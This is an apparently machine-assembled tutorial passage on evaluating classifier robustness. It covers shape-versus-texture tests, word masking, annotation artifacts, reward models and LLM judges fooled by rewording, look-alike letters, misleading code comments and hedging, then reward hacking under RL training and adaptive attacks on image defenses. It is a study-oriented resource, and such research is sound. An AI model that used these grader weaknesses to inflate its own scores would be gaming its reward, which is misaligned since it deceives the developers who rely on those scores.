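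| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The first ResNet-50's accuracy fell by almost three-quarters when the pieces were shuffled. Each piece keeps its texture, so accuracy should have fallen only slightly if the network had relied on texture alone. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance.

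The columns are not directly comparable, though. Burgert and colleagues found that typical smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Part of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore exist because the shuffle removed more shape than the smoothing removed texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may introduce such artifacts and can't isolate the properties perfectly.

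A test that puts shape and texture in conflict can disagree with a test that removes one of them, even about a classifier whose workings we know completely. Suppose the classifier's score is 2 × shape + texture, where both are +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the sign of the score determines the predicted class. An image with shape +1 and texture −1 scores 1, so the classifier follows shape. But if the conflicting texture also fills the background and counts three times as much, the score is 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier follows texture. Removing texture from an ordinary image of the first class leaves a score of 2, and removing shape leaves 1. If other variation in the image can lower the score by up to 1.5, only removing shape causes errors. The conflict test with the textured background would suggest that the classifier relies on texture, and the removal test would suggest that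 it relies on shape.

Removing a property is similar to measuring its importance, because it shows how much accuracy depends on that property. A conflict test is closer to measuring sensitivity, because it shows which property determines the prediction when two properties conflict. But neither test searches for the worst change, so good results on both would not show that a classifier can withstand an attack.

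The features a classifier relies on also depend on the images it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on five medical and five aerial or satellite datasets. The medical classifiers differed most from classifiers of everyday photographs in how they responded to the removal of color, except on chest X-rays, which have no color. Classifiers of aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, perhaps because fields and residential areas differ more in surface than in outline.

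## Text classifiers and reward models under changes of wording

A word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can be darkened by one grey level. A text classifier converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, but a point slightly away from one word's embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. Researchers therefore count altered words or require a rewrite to keep the meaning. Counting words can miss a large change in meaning, since adding "not" can reverse the correct label. The second rule needs a reader or another model to judge whether a longer rewrite still means the same thing.

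Feature importance is no easier to measure for text. Permutation importance would replace the fourth word of a review with the fourth word of another review, which mostly produces nonsense. Deleting a word or masking it with a placeholder also produces sentences that people rarely write. The classifier still gives an output for these sentences, as a network detector does for flows that break protocol rules.

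### Deleting the least important words

The simplest importance score for a word is the confidence that a classifier loses without it:

importance of word i = p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i),

where y is the label that the classifier predicts for the full text x. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a faster gradient-based approximation of this score to shorten texts. They removed the least important word, recalculated the scores, and continued for as long as the prediction stayed the same. The words that matter most should be the last to go.

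In one example, a model had to mark the phrase in a passage that answered a question. The passage said that Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model still marked the right phrase, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Such fragments were typical. A search for the shortest ones reduced both questions about passages and questions about images to an average of 2.3 words. Crowd workers' accuracy fell from 81% to 32% on the passages and from 76% to 41% on the images when they were given the fragments instead of the full questions. When they had to choose between such a fragment and one made by deleting words at random, they picked each about equally often.

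These fragments show the reverse of the problem that adversarial examples show, because the model's output stays the same after the information behind it has been removed. They are not adversarial examples themselves, since a question that consists of "did" has no correct answer for the model to miss. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence, since ordinary training never rewards a model for being unsure about nonsense. When they trained the models to be uncertain about the fragments, the average length of the shortened passage questions rose to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. The average for the image questions rose only to 2.9 words.

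Another of their examples shows that a word with a low importance score can still be essential to a question's meaning. A passage says where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practiced before the Super Bowl. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the least important word was "Broncos". The score describes the model correctly, since deleting the word hardly changed its confidence. But a reader needs the word to know which team the question is about, and deleting it does not test what the model would do if someone replaced it with "Panthers".

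The scores also depend on which other words are present. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

### Masking the most important words

A common test of explanations works in the opposite direction. It masks the words with the highest attributions first and records how soon the prediction changes, on the theory that a good explanation finds the words that matter. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, examined a version that replaces tokens (words or pieces of words) with an "unknown" marker until the label changes. The score is

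fidelity = 1 − average share of tokens masked when the label changes,

and a text whose label never changes counts as fully masked. Some researchers had also used such scores to compare models, treating a higher score as a sign that a model is easier to interpret.

Crothers and colleagues calculated fidelity for two widely used language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which developers had adapted to four classification tasks. They used the same attribution method, Integrated Gradients, throughout. Each cell lists the result for BERT first and RoBERTa second.

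| Texts | F1 score | Fidelity | Label never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0% / 86.0% |
| Civil Comments, toxic or not | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| Tweets about climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14.0% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two models classify almost equally well, yet BERT's fidelity is two and a half times RoBERTa's. About 91% of these comments are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment does not make it toxic. RoBERTa kept its label on 86% of the comments however many words were masked (last column), and the test counted each of these as a failure. The figures imply that in the remaining 14%, the label changed after only about 16% of the tokens were masked. Where BERT's label changed, it took masking about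 67%. RoBERTa's low score therefore comes mainly from comments where keeping the label was sensible.

Masked texts are also unlike anything in the training data. Crothers and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of masked and complete texts. In movie reviews, which averaged 12 tokens, masking just two tokens moved the representation far from those of complete reviews. A model's output on such texts depends on accidents of its training. One review began "The beautiful images and solemn words". Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the model's confidence that the review was positive from 99% to 72%, but masking two more words raised it to 95%.

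Masking words to measure their importance closely resembles an adversarial attack. A BERT classifier of news headlines labelled a report about a Venezuelan recall vote "world news". Replacing "vote" with "election" changed the label to "business news", and so did masking "vote". The correct label stayed the same in both cases, so both altered headlines are adversarial examples if the attacker may blank out words. Masking "beautiful" in a positive review is different because it may change the correct label.

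The test therefore measures sensitivity to one particular search, in which an attacker blanks out words in order of importance. Blanking out another set of words might change the label sooner. Crothers and colleagues accept that the test can still compare two explanations of the same model. Across different models, a high score may indicate a good explanation or a fragile classifier. Training on attacked texts did not have a consistent effect either. It left RoBERTa's fidelity on movie reviews between 42 and 49, but raised it on Civil Comments from 5 to between 60 and 87, depending on the attack.

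### Hypotheses that give away the label

Shallow cues can also be important because of the data rather than the test. In natural language inference, a classifier labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

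In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label, though without the premises it should have done no better than guessing. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied texts, it was right about 53% of the time.

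The cues came from shortcuts the workers took in writing hypotheses. One worker contradicted a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks with "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Words such as "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction, as did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. Entailed hypotheses used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", which also appear in the example the workers received as guidance. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long because workers added a purpose or detail missing from the premise.

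Such words help a classifier trained on these data predict the label, and they will have high permutation importance on a test set with the same patterns. These cues are also easy to attack, because a writer can change "Nobody is awake" to "Everyone is asleep" without changing the correct label.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that the model relies heavily on cues, although 72.7% is far above chance and the second group may also be harder for other reasons. Deleting the easy examples would not solve the problem. If we drop every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in the other two classes and becomes a cue for those. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language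 Inference* (2024) also found cues in data written by language models, so hurried people are not the only source. These cues carried over better from one language model's data to another's than to SNLI.

### Reward models and rewritten answers

Much current text classification consists of grading the answers of language models. A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer and returns a score r. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers between which people have chosen, using

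Pr(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. They tested ten leading reward models of late 2024. Seven score each answer, while the other three are language models that read both answers and name the better one. The table shows accuracy before and after some of the changes for two scoring models and one of the language models.

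| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
| One word deleted | 91% → 89% | 88% → 86% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (math) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
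| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

The math row shows the effect of a cue like those in SNLI. In RewardBench, the result appears in a typeset box in every correct math solution and under an "Answer" heading in every wrong one. Swapping the two formats lowered the first model's accuracy by 22 points and left the second's unchanged, although the two models were almost equally accurate before the swap.

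The comments in the last two rows do not affect what a program does. Accuracy barely changed when both programs had the same comment, but two of the three models did worse than chance when the comments differed. Some people might also rate code lower if "bad" appeared throughout it, so not every reversal is clearly an error.

Paraphrase is the most realistic change but also the hardest to judge. A language model rewrote the prompt and both answers, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample to see whether the meaning had stayed the same. If people had preferred an answer for its style, the rewrite may have removed their reason for preferring it. If the labels still hold, the first model's fall from 91% to 75% means that at least 18% of its correctly ranked pairs changed order. Someone able to rewrite all of the text could reverse at least that share, because Wu and colleagues did not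 tailor the changes to any particular model.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a reward model's gradients to search for rewrites that reverse the model's correct rankings. It measures exposure as the share of correctly ranked pairs that these rewrites reverse.

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. With s for the human score and ỹ for a paraphrase of answer y, they minimized

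(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

On ordinary chat, the training lowered accuracy on unaltered pairs from 93.6% to 90.5% but raised it on altered pairs from 78.3% to 82.6%. It also improved accuracy on changes that it had not included. On safety, however, accuracy fell for both altered and unaltered pairs.

Accuracy is a poor guide to stability in other domains too. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge from images whether a robot has completed its task. Many general-purpose models changed their judgment of the same recording when the task description was paraphrased, while models trained specifically to give rewards were considerably more stable. Increasing model size alone did not solve the problem.

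### The wording of the grader's instructions

Developers also use general language models as graders, or "judges", by giving them written instructions. Judges can be sensitive to the wording of these instructions, so two evaluators with the same question can get different results. This sensitivity does not give the person or model under assessment a way to cheat, because the operator writes the instructions.

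To measure this, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items under pairs of equivalent instructions. One instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and its partner whether it is "accurate", and both require a yes or no. A judge may also contradict itself when it sees identical instructions twice, so they compare two rates:

cost of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between identical repeats.

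If a judge gives the same verdict 98% of the time when instructions are identical and 90% of the time when their wording changes, its agreement falls by 8 points. A judge with rates of 70% and 69% would seem almost unaffected by wording, but only because its verdicts already varied under identical instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions where agreement under identical instructions is below 90%.

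Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two the effect exceeded the threshold set for practical importance. The effect was about three times as large for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 as for the next most affected task. An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, exaggerated the problem because one of its supposed paraphrases reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no".

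Rating scales may cause part of the instability. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of open-weight models that scored the same text differently on a 1–5 scale and as true or false. They found that both formats relied on a shared internal judgment, which separate, fragile components converted into each format. A model's internal judgment can therefore be sound even when its reported score is not. This can't fully explain the coherence result, which remained the largest of the four when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to two values.

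Judgments vary much less on clear cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found an average accuracy of 96.5% across 60 judge designs, with a range from 92.7% to 98.3%. But the judges' leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one, and two designs that differed only in the underlying model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that on easy tasks, such as classifying movie reviews, current models withstand changes to the prompt far better than chance would predict. It also finds that different kinds of change act much like interchangeable noise, though this finding applies to the average change, not the worst one.

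### Length, formatting and hedging

Graders often give higher scores to long answers, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as further cues. The effect of length can look mild on ordinary answers. *PIKA* (2025) scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward. The longest answer scored highest for 30.8% of prompts, against 20% expected by chance. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor.

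That correlation measures importance, and part of it may be justified, since a longer answer can be more complete. *BiasReducer* (2026) rules out this justification by collecting 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

To test reward models for length bias, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had a language model write three solutions to each of a set of school math problems: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (about 170 to 180 words) and a padded correct one of about 480 words. A reward model without this bias should prefer each correct solution to the wrong one equally often. An older model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models scored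 padded correct solutions too low. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

Hedging had a larger effect. Prefixing a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five reward models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged.

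### Training a model on the grader's scores

Researchers chose the rewrites discussed so far in advance. When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, the training searches for answers that score well, which has the same effect as an attacker who can submit any answer the language model can produce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that these answers may be rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

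The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalizes distance from the original model. Its exact solution is

new probability of answer y ∝ original probability of y × exp( r(x, y) / β ),

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a stock phrase that adds 1 to the score without improving the answer, and let β = 0.1. Other things being equal, the odds of the phrase are multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so they rise from 1:999 to about 22:1. The phrase then appears in 96% of answers. On a test set of ordinary answers, deleting it would have changed one score in 1,000, so its importance would have looked negligible.

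*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. More generally, as *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts, optimizing a learned reward beyond some point makes answers worse, as judged by a more trustworthy "gold" reward model. Graders that follow a written list of criteria have the same weakness. Choosing a grader with a better test score may not help either. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), graders that reason before they score beat simpler graders on validation data, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when developers trained models on their scores.

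Removing one cue can leave the others open to exploitation. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model on the scores of a leading reward model, with a deduction for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the model gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. In training without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed the same, so the deduction caused the shift.

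Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to score well shifted from making answers longer to making them more confident. This is consistent with an earlier test by Fein and colleagues, in which the same reward model scored flat statements higher than hedged ones. But leaving out hedges also shortens answers, so the length deduction could have made answers more confident even if the reward model scored hedged and unhedged statements equally.

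A typical correction estimates how strongly the score varies with length on a fixed set of answers and subtracts that amount, so the corrected scores for those answers no longer depend on length. The trained model, however, produces different answers, on which the corrected score may still depend on length or depend more on something else. Lamparth and colleagues prove, without relying on their experiment, that a correction that works, one that shifts the bias and one that lowers quality can all look identical on the fixed set, even to someone who knows the true quality of every answer in it. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

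## How to design a robustness evaluation

A robustness evaluation has to include a search for weaknesses, because a fixed set of test inputs can't show what such a search would find, as the corrections for length bias in reward models illustrated. Before seeing any results, the evaluator should set limits on what the search can change, since almost any classifier fails if an attacker can change everything.

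### The steps in order

1. State what the classifier is for and who might interfere with it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to consider why they are evaluating a model before they choose how, because the harm an attacker can do depends on the domain. If nobody could gain from interfering, it may be enough to measure importance and test ordinary changes in the data.
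2. List what each of these people can change, in which direction, how far and at what cost. Exposure is undefined without this list. Writing it down early also prevents the evaluator from dropping a change later because the classifier handles it badly.
3. Measure importance by both permutation and removal, for groups of features as well as single ones. Removal importance gives the price of dropping a feature as a defense, and permutation importance shows the current model's reliance on it. A zero on both is no reason to skip the feature in the attacks.
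4. Measure the exposure of each changeable feature alone, over its whole permitted range. Values from the test set are not enough, because an attacker can go beyond them. This step is cheap, and for tree ensembles it can be exact.
5. Attack all the changeable features together, inside the set of valid inputs. Adding features to a set can never reduce its exposure, so if the full set has low exposure, every smaller set does too. If the full set has high exposure, attacks on smaller sets show which features to protect.
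6. After adding any defense, repeat the attacks with an adaptive one. A defense can stop a particular search without removing the inputs that fool the classifier.
7. Test ordinary distribution shift separately, using later data, new customers or new equipment. Robustness to altered inputs doesn't guarantee good results here, as Zaro's tests on unseen attack families showed.

### What attacks and proofs establish

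A successful attack proves that an input is exposed, while a certified bound proves that an input is safe. Together they bracket the truth:

exposure found by attack ≤ true exposure ≤ 1 − certified share,

where the certified share is the proportion of correctly classified inputs for which a proof rules out any flip.

The lower and upper bounds on exposure can be close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a network for handwritten digits that classified 98.38% of unaltered images correctly. When every pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, their attacks left 93.96% of images correctly classified, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. The exposure is therefore between 4.5% and 5.1% of the images the network originally classified correctly.

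That network's developers had trained it to make such proofs possible. For other models the range may be wide. If an attack flips 5% of inputs and the proof covers only 20%, the share an attacker could flip is anywhere from 5% to 80%. Whoever approves the classifier should then plan for 80%, although that upper bound may be loose, as it was for the tree ensemble trained on web spam.

A failed attack on its own is weak evidence that a classifier is robust. Suppose one in 100,000 permitted changes to an input flips the classifier's label. Someone who tries 10,000 changes at random will find none that flip it about 90% of the time. A guided search is more likely to find one, but only if the information guiding it is reliable.

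### Results at several budgets

The attacker's budget is the largest permitted change, and the ranking of two classifiers can depend on it. For example, suppose an attacker can flip 20% of classifier A's inputs with a change of 1, but needs a change of 4 to flip 70% of classifier B's, and no change up to 10 flips any of the other inputs. A is then less robust than B at a budget of 2 but more robust at a budget of 5.

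| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure at budget 2 | 20% | 0% |
| Exposure at budget 5 | 20% | 70% |
| Average accuracy, budgets 0 to 3 | 87% | 100% |
| Average accuracy, budgets 0 to 10 | 82% | 58% |

Both classifiers get all unaltered inputs right. B is the better choice against an attacker with a budget of 2, and A against one with a budget of 5. If we average over budgets, as the Robustness Index of Rajhans and Khawarey does, the winner depends on the largest budget included. A curve of exposure against budget lets readers compare the classifiers at the budget they expect an attacker to have.

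The accuracy ranking of real classifiers can also reverse under attack. Croce and Hein tested two image networks that were 92.82% and 89.69% accurate on unaltered photographs. When attacks could change each color value by up to 8/255, the first network's accuracy fell to 26.93% and the second's to 59.53%.

The curve can also reveal a faulty attack. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so true exposure never falls as the budget grows. If the measured curve dips, the attack's search has failed somewhere.

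### How evaluations went wrong from 2018 to 2020

Many early defenses looked strong because they disabled the attacks their designers tested them with. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of them relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless for guiding an attack. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

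When a defense rounds pixel values, its output stays constant until a pixel crosses a rounding threshold, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't give a gradient search a direction. But rounding barely alters the image, so Athalye and colleagues ran the real defense to get the output, then calculated the slope as if such preprocessing left the image unchanged. The resulting slope is slightly wrong but accurate enough to find adversarial examples. For defenses that add randomness, they averaged the slope over many random draws.

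They also list signs that a search is failing:

- An attack with one step does more damage than an attack with many.
- An attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can.
- Some inputs survive even when the attacker may change everything without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

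The first sign still appears in recent work, including the 2026 phishing experiment by Rajhans and Khawarey.

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defenses from leading conferences and still circumvented all of them, without needing new techniques. The defenses' designers had often reused an attack adapted to someone else's defense without adapting it to their own.

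One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the output jump, so the local slope doesn't predict the output beyond the next jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slope over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

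Another defense was meant to detect altered images by adding noise and checking whether the network's scores changed unusually. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks tend to produce images on which the network is either barely or extremely confident, and both kinds stand out. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. After they also made the attack withstand noise, the defense detected none of the altered images.

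A third defense was so random that it misclassified the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the image until the defense made a mistake. At a 5% error rate, 14 attempts give a more than 50% chance of at least one mistake.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to automate a reasonable minimum test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. Three use gradients in different ways, and the fourth uses only random search. The variety matters because a single attack can fail badly. For example, one network kept 89.48% accuracy under one of the four attacks and 0% under another.

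"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" applied AutoAttack to 49 published models that don't use randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the designers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The largest drop was from a reported 64.25% to zero.

Part of the cause was a weakness in the usual PGD attack. When a network is extremely confident, its error changes so little with the input that the computer rounds the slope to zero. Dividing all the class scores by a constant doesn't change any predictions, but it can restore a usable slope. Croce and Hein therefore used an error measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

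A standard suite can't replace an attack designed for the defense. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of a k-Winners-Take-All network from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, whereas the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues left 0.16% on a similar version. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The RobustBench leaderboard lists the accuracy under AutoAttack for more than 120 models alongside the best known accuracy, which other attacks can lower further, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

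### The position in 2025 and 2026

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider robustness to even small, bounded changes to the input still largely unsolved, and find that many evaluations still lack rigor. They argue that large language models have made matters worse, because researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack and attackers can submit almost any text. Developers also update many models without notice, so researchers cannot repeat a test on the same version.

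Automated attack searches are less reliable for testing language models than for testing image models. Rando and colleagues note that people still find better attacks by hand than programs do, so an automated suite may miss much of a model's vulnerability. Using another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded is also risky. If a defense filters answers in much the same way as the judge, it can score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful answers that the judge also misses.

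Rando and colleagues address the objection that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that developers may have reduced typical failures, but see little improvement in the worst case. They also address the objection that small changes to images were always a simplified substitute for the real problem, which researchers have now turned to. They answer that progress on the real problem is unlikely without progress on well-defined parts of it. They ask researchers to say whether a study aims to expose a practical danger or advance scientific understanding, and to judge it accordingly.

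Classifiers with a narrow task avoid some of these difficulties. A bank usually finds out eventually whether a payment was fraudulent, so it can tell when the classifier was wrong. It still has to judge which changes a fraudster could make to a payment.

### Attacks that have to work

Altered feature values are useful to an attacker only if something real can produce them. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish three increasingly strict checks on altered network traffic. The first requires the traffic to obey the protocol's rules, the second also requires it to resemble the data, and the third also requires an evaluator to confirm that real network events could have produced it. An attacker's traffic must obey the protocol and come from real network events, but the attacker may be willing to send traffic unlike any in the data.

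The search should apply the constraints from the start:

maximize the classifier's error on z, over valid inputs z within the budget.

Repairing an altered input afterwards, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues did, tests a weaker attacker who ignores the rules while searching.

For programs or documents, the most reliable method is to alter the object, check that it still works, recalculate its features and query the classifier. Changing only the features can overstate the classifier's vulnerability, because it may call for a file that nobody can build, or understate it, because one easy edit to a program may change dozens of features at once. In the Android competition, altering app files hurt Sec-SVM more than 25 direct feature changes did, but hurt Drebin less.

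A more basic objection to worst-case tests is that they simulate attackers who hardly exist. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that abundant evidence suggests actual attackers use simple tactics. Its material includes 100 evasive phishing pages and data from a 2021 anti-phishing challenge. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detection, where attackers can't see the detector's gradients, operators don't design detectors for outsiders to query, and the features constrain one another. The paper considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model more practical than gradient attacks, and most defenses against gradient attacks poor value.

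The evaluator uses gradients to find weak inputs quickly, but an attacker may reach the same inputs another way. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best one at each step. If real attackers can make only the changes on the evaluator's list, their success rate can't exceed the true worst-case exposure, however they search.

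This answer has limits. The list may omit something attackers do, such as replacing the text of a phishing page with a picture of it. The search may also be weak, so the measured exposure is only a lower limit on the worst case, and a patient attacker could exceed it. If the evaluator permits changes that nobody could make, an exposure of 100% is a valid upper limit but doesn't help in deciding what to fix.

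An evaluator can treat the number of queries as another budget, and report the model's exposure to an attacker who may try ten blind changes alongside its exposure to one with full knowledge of the model. If only the second is high, keeping the model secret and limiting queries may delay a successful attack, though that protection would end if the model leaked.

### Dividing influence by detectability

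Attackers may also have to avoid a separate detector. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (Chowdhury, Li and Wang, 2026) studies this problem in power grids. Operators calculate how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost, and a neural network can approximate this calculation quickly. An attacker who falsifies the demand readings could shift the generators' output, but a detector checks whether the readings are consistent with each other.

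They score each reading by

vulnerability = Shapley value for the generator settings / Shapley value for the detector.

The detector in the formula is an autoencoder, here a network trained to reconstruct normal readings. A reading scores high if it strongly affects the generators but hardly affects the reconstruction.

For a simple linear system, the ratio ranks single readings correctly by their worst case. Suppose that moving reading i by δ changes the output by aᵢ·δ and raises the detector's alarm score by bᵢ·δ, and that the alarm sounds when the score exceeds τ. The reading can then move by at most τ/bᵢ without setting off the alarm, which changes the output by τ·aᵢ/bᵢ. If each Shapley value is proportional to its slope (aᵢ or bᵢ) times the reading's normal variation, the variation cancels and the ratio is proportional to this largest undetected change in output.

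Chowdhury and colleagues compared the ratio with direct tests on three simulated grids and six kinds of detector. For each reading, they searched for the largest change that the detector missed, recorded the effect on the generator settings, and added up the effects over 5,000 cases. On the largest grid, with 198 readings, 70–75% of the readings in the top 10% by the ratio were also in the top 10% in the direct tests. When they ranked readings only by influence on the generators, ignoring the detector, the overlap was only 20–25%.

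But a ratio of two averages can't measure a worst case in general. If the detector almost ignores a reading, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes huge, even if the reading hardly affects the output. Suppose τ is 0.1 and no reading can move by more than 1. A reading with a = 0.01 and b = 0.001 has a ratio of 10, but its largest effect is 0.01. A reading with a = 1 and b = 0.2 has a ratio of 5, but it can move by 0.5 without being detected and change the output by 0.5.

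Scoring readings separately also misses coordinated changes. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5·x₃, all three readings start at zero, and the alarm sounds if |x₁ − x₂| + 0.2·|x₃| exceeds 0.1. An attacker who changes one reading without setting off the alarm can move x₁ or x₂ by at most 0.1, which changes the output by 0.1, or x₃ by at most 0.5, which changes the output by 0.25. The ratios of output change to alarm score are 1, 1 and 2.5, so x₃ looks most vulnerable. But an attacker who raises both x₁ and x₂ by 1 changes the output by 2 while the alarm score stays at zero.

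The direct tests don't reveal this weakness, because they too change one reading at a time, and Chowdhury and colleagues leave joint changes to future work. The tests also add up effects over many cases, so a reading that causes a disaster in one case out of 5,000 can rank below one that always causes a small disturbance. The ratio, like the evenness of attributions in malware detection, can help evaluators decide where to look first. To find the worst case, they should search for the joint change that has the largest effect without triggering the detector.

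### A report on a fraud detector

An invented fraud detector shows what the finished report might look like. A bank tests it on 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 genuine payments:

| Recent dispute in bank's records | New device | Unfamiliar location | Fraudulent payments | Genuine payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 300 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 500 | 20 |
| yes | no | no | 100 | 0 |
| no | no | no | 100 | 980 |

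The fourth feature is the time the payer spends on the payment page. It is between 10 and 60 seconds for every payment in the test and unrelated to fraud. The detector calculates

score = 4·dispute + 2·device + 2·location − 0.01·seconds,

where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, and flags a payment if the score is at least 1. It catches 900 frauds and wrongly flags 20 genuine payments, so its accuracy is 94%.

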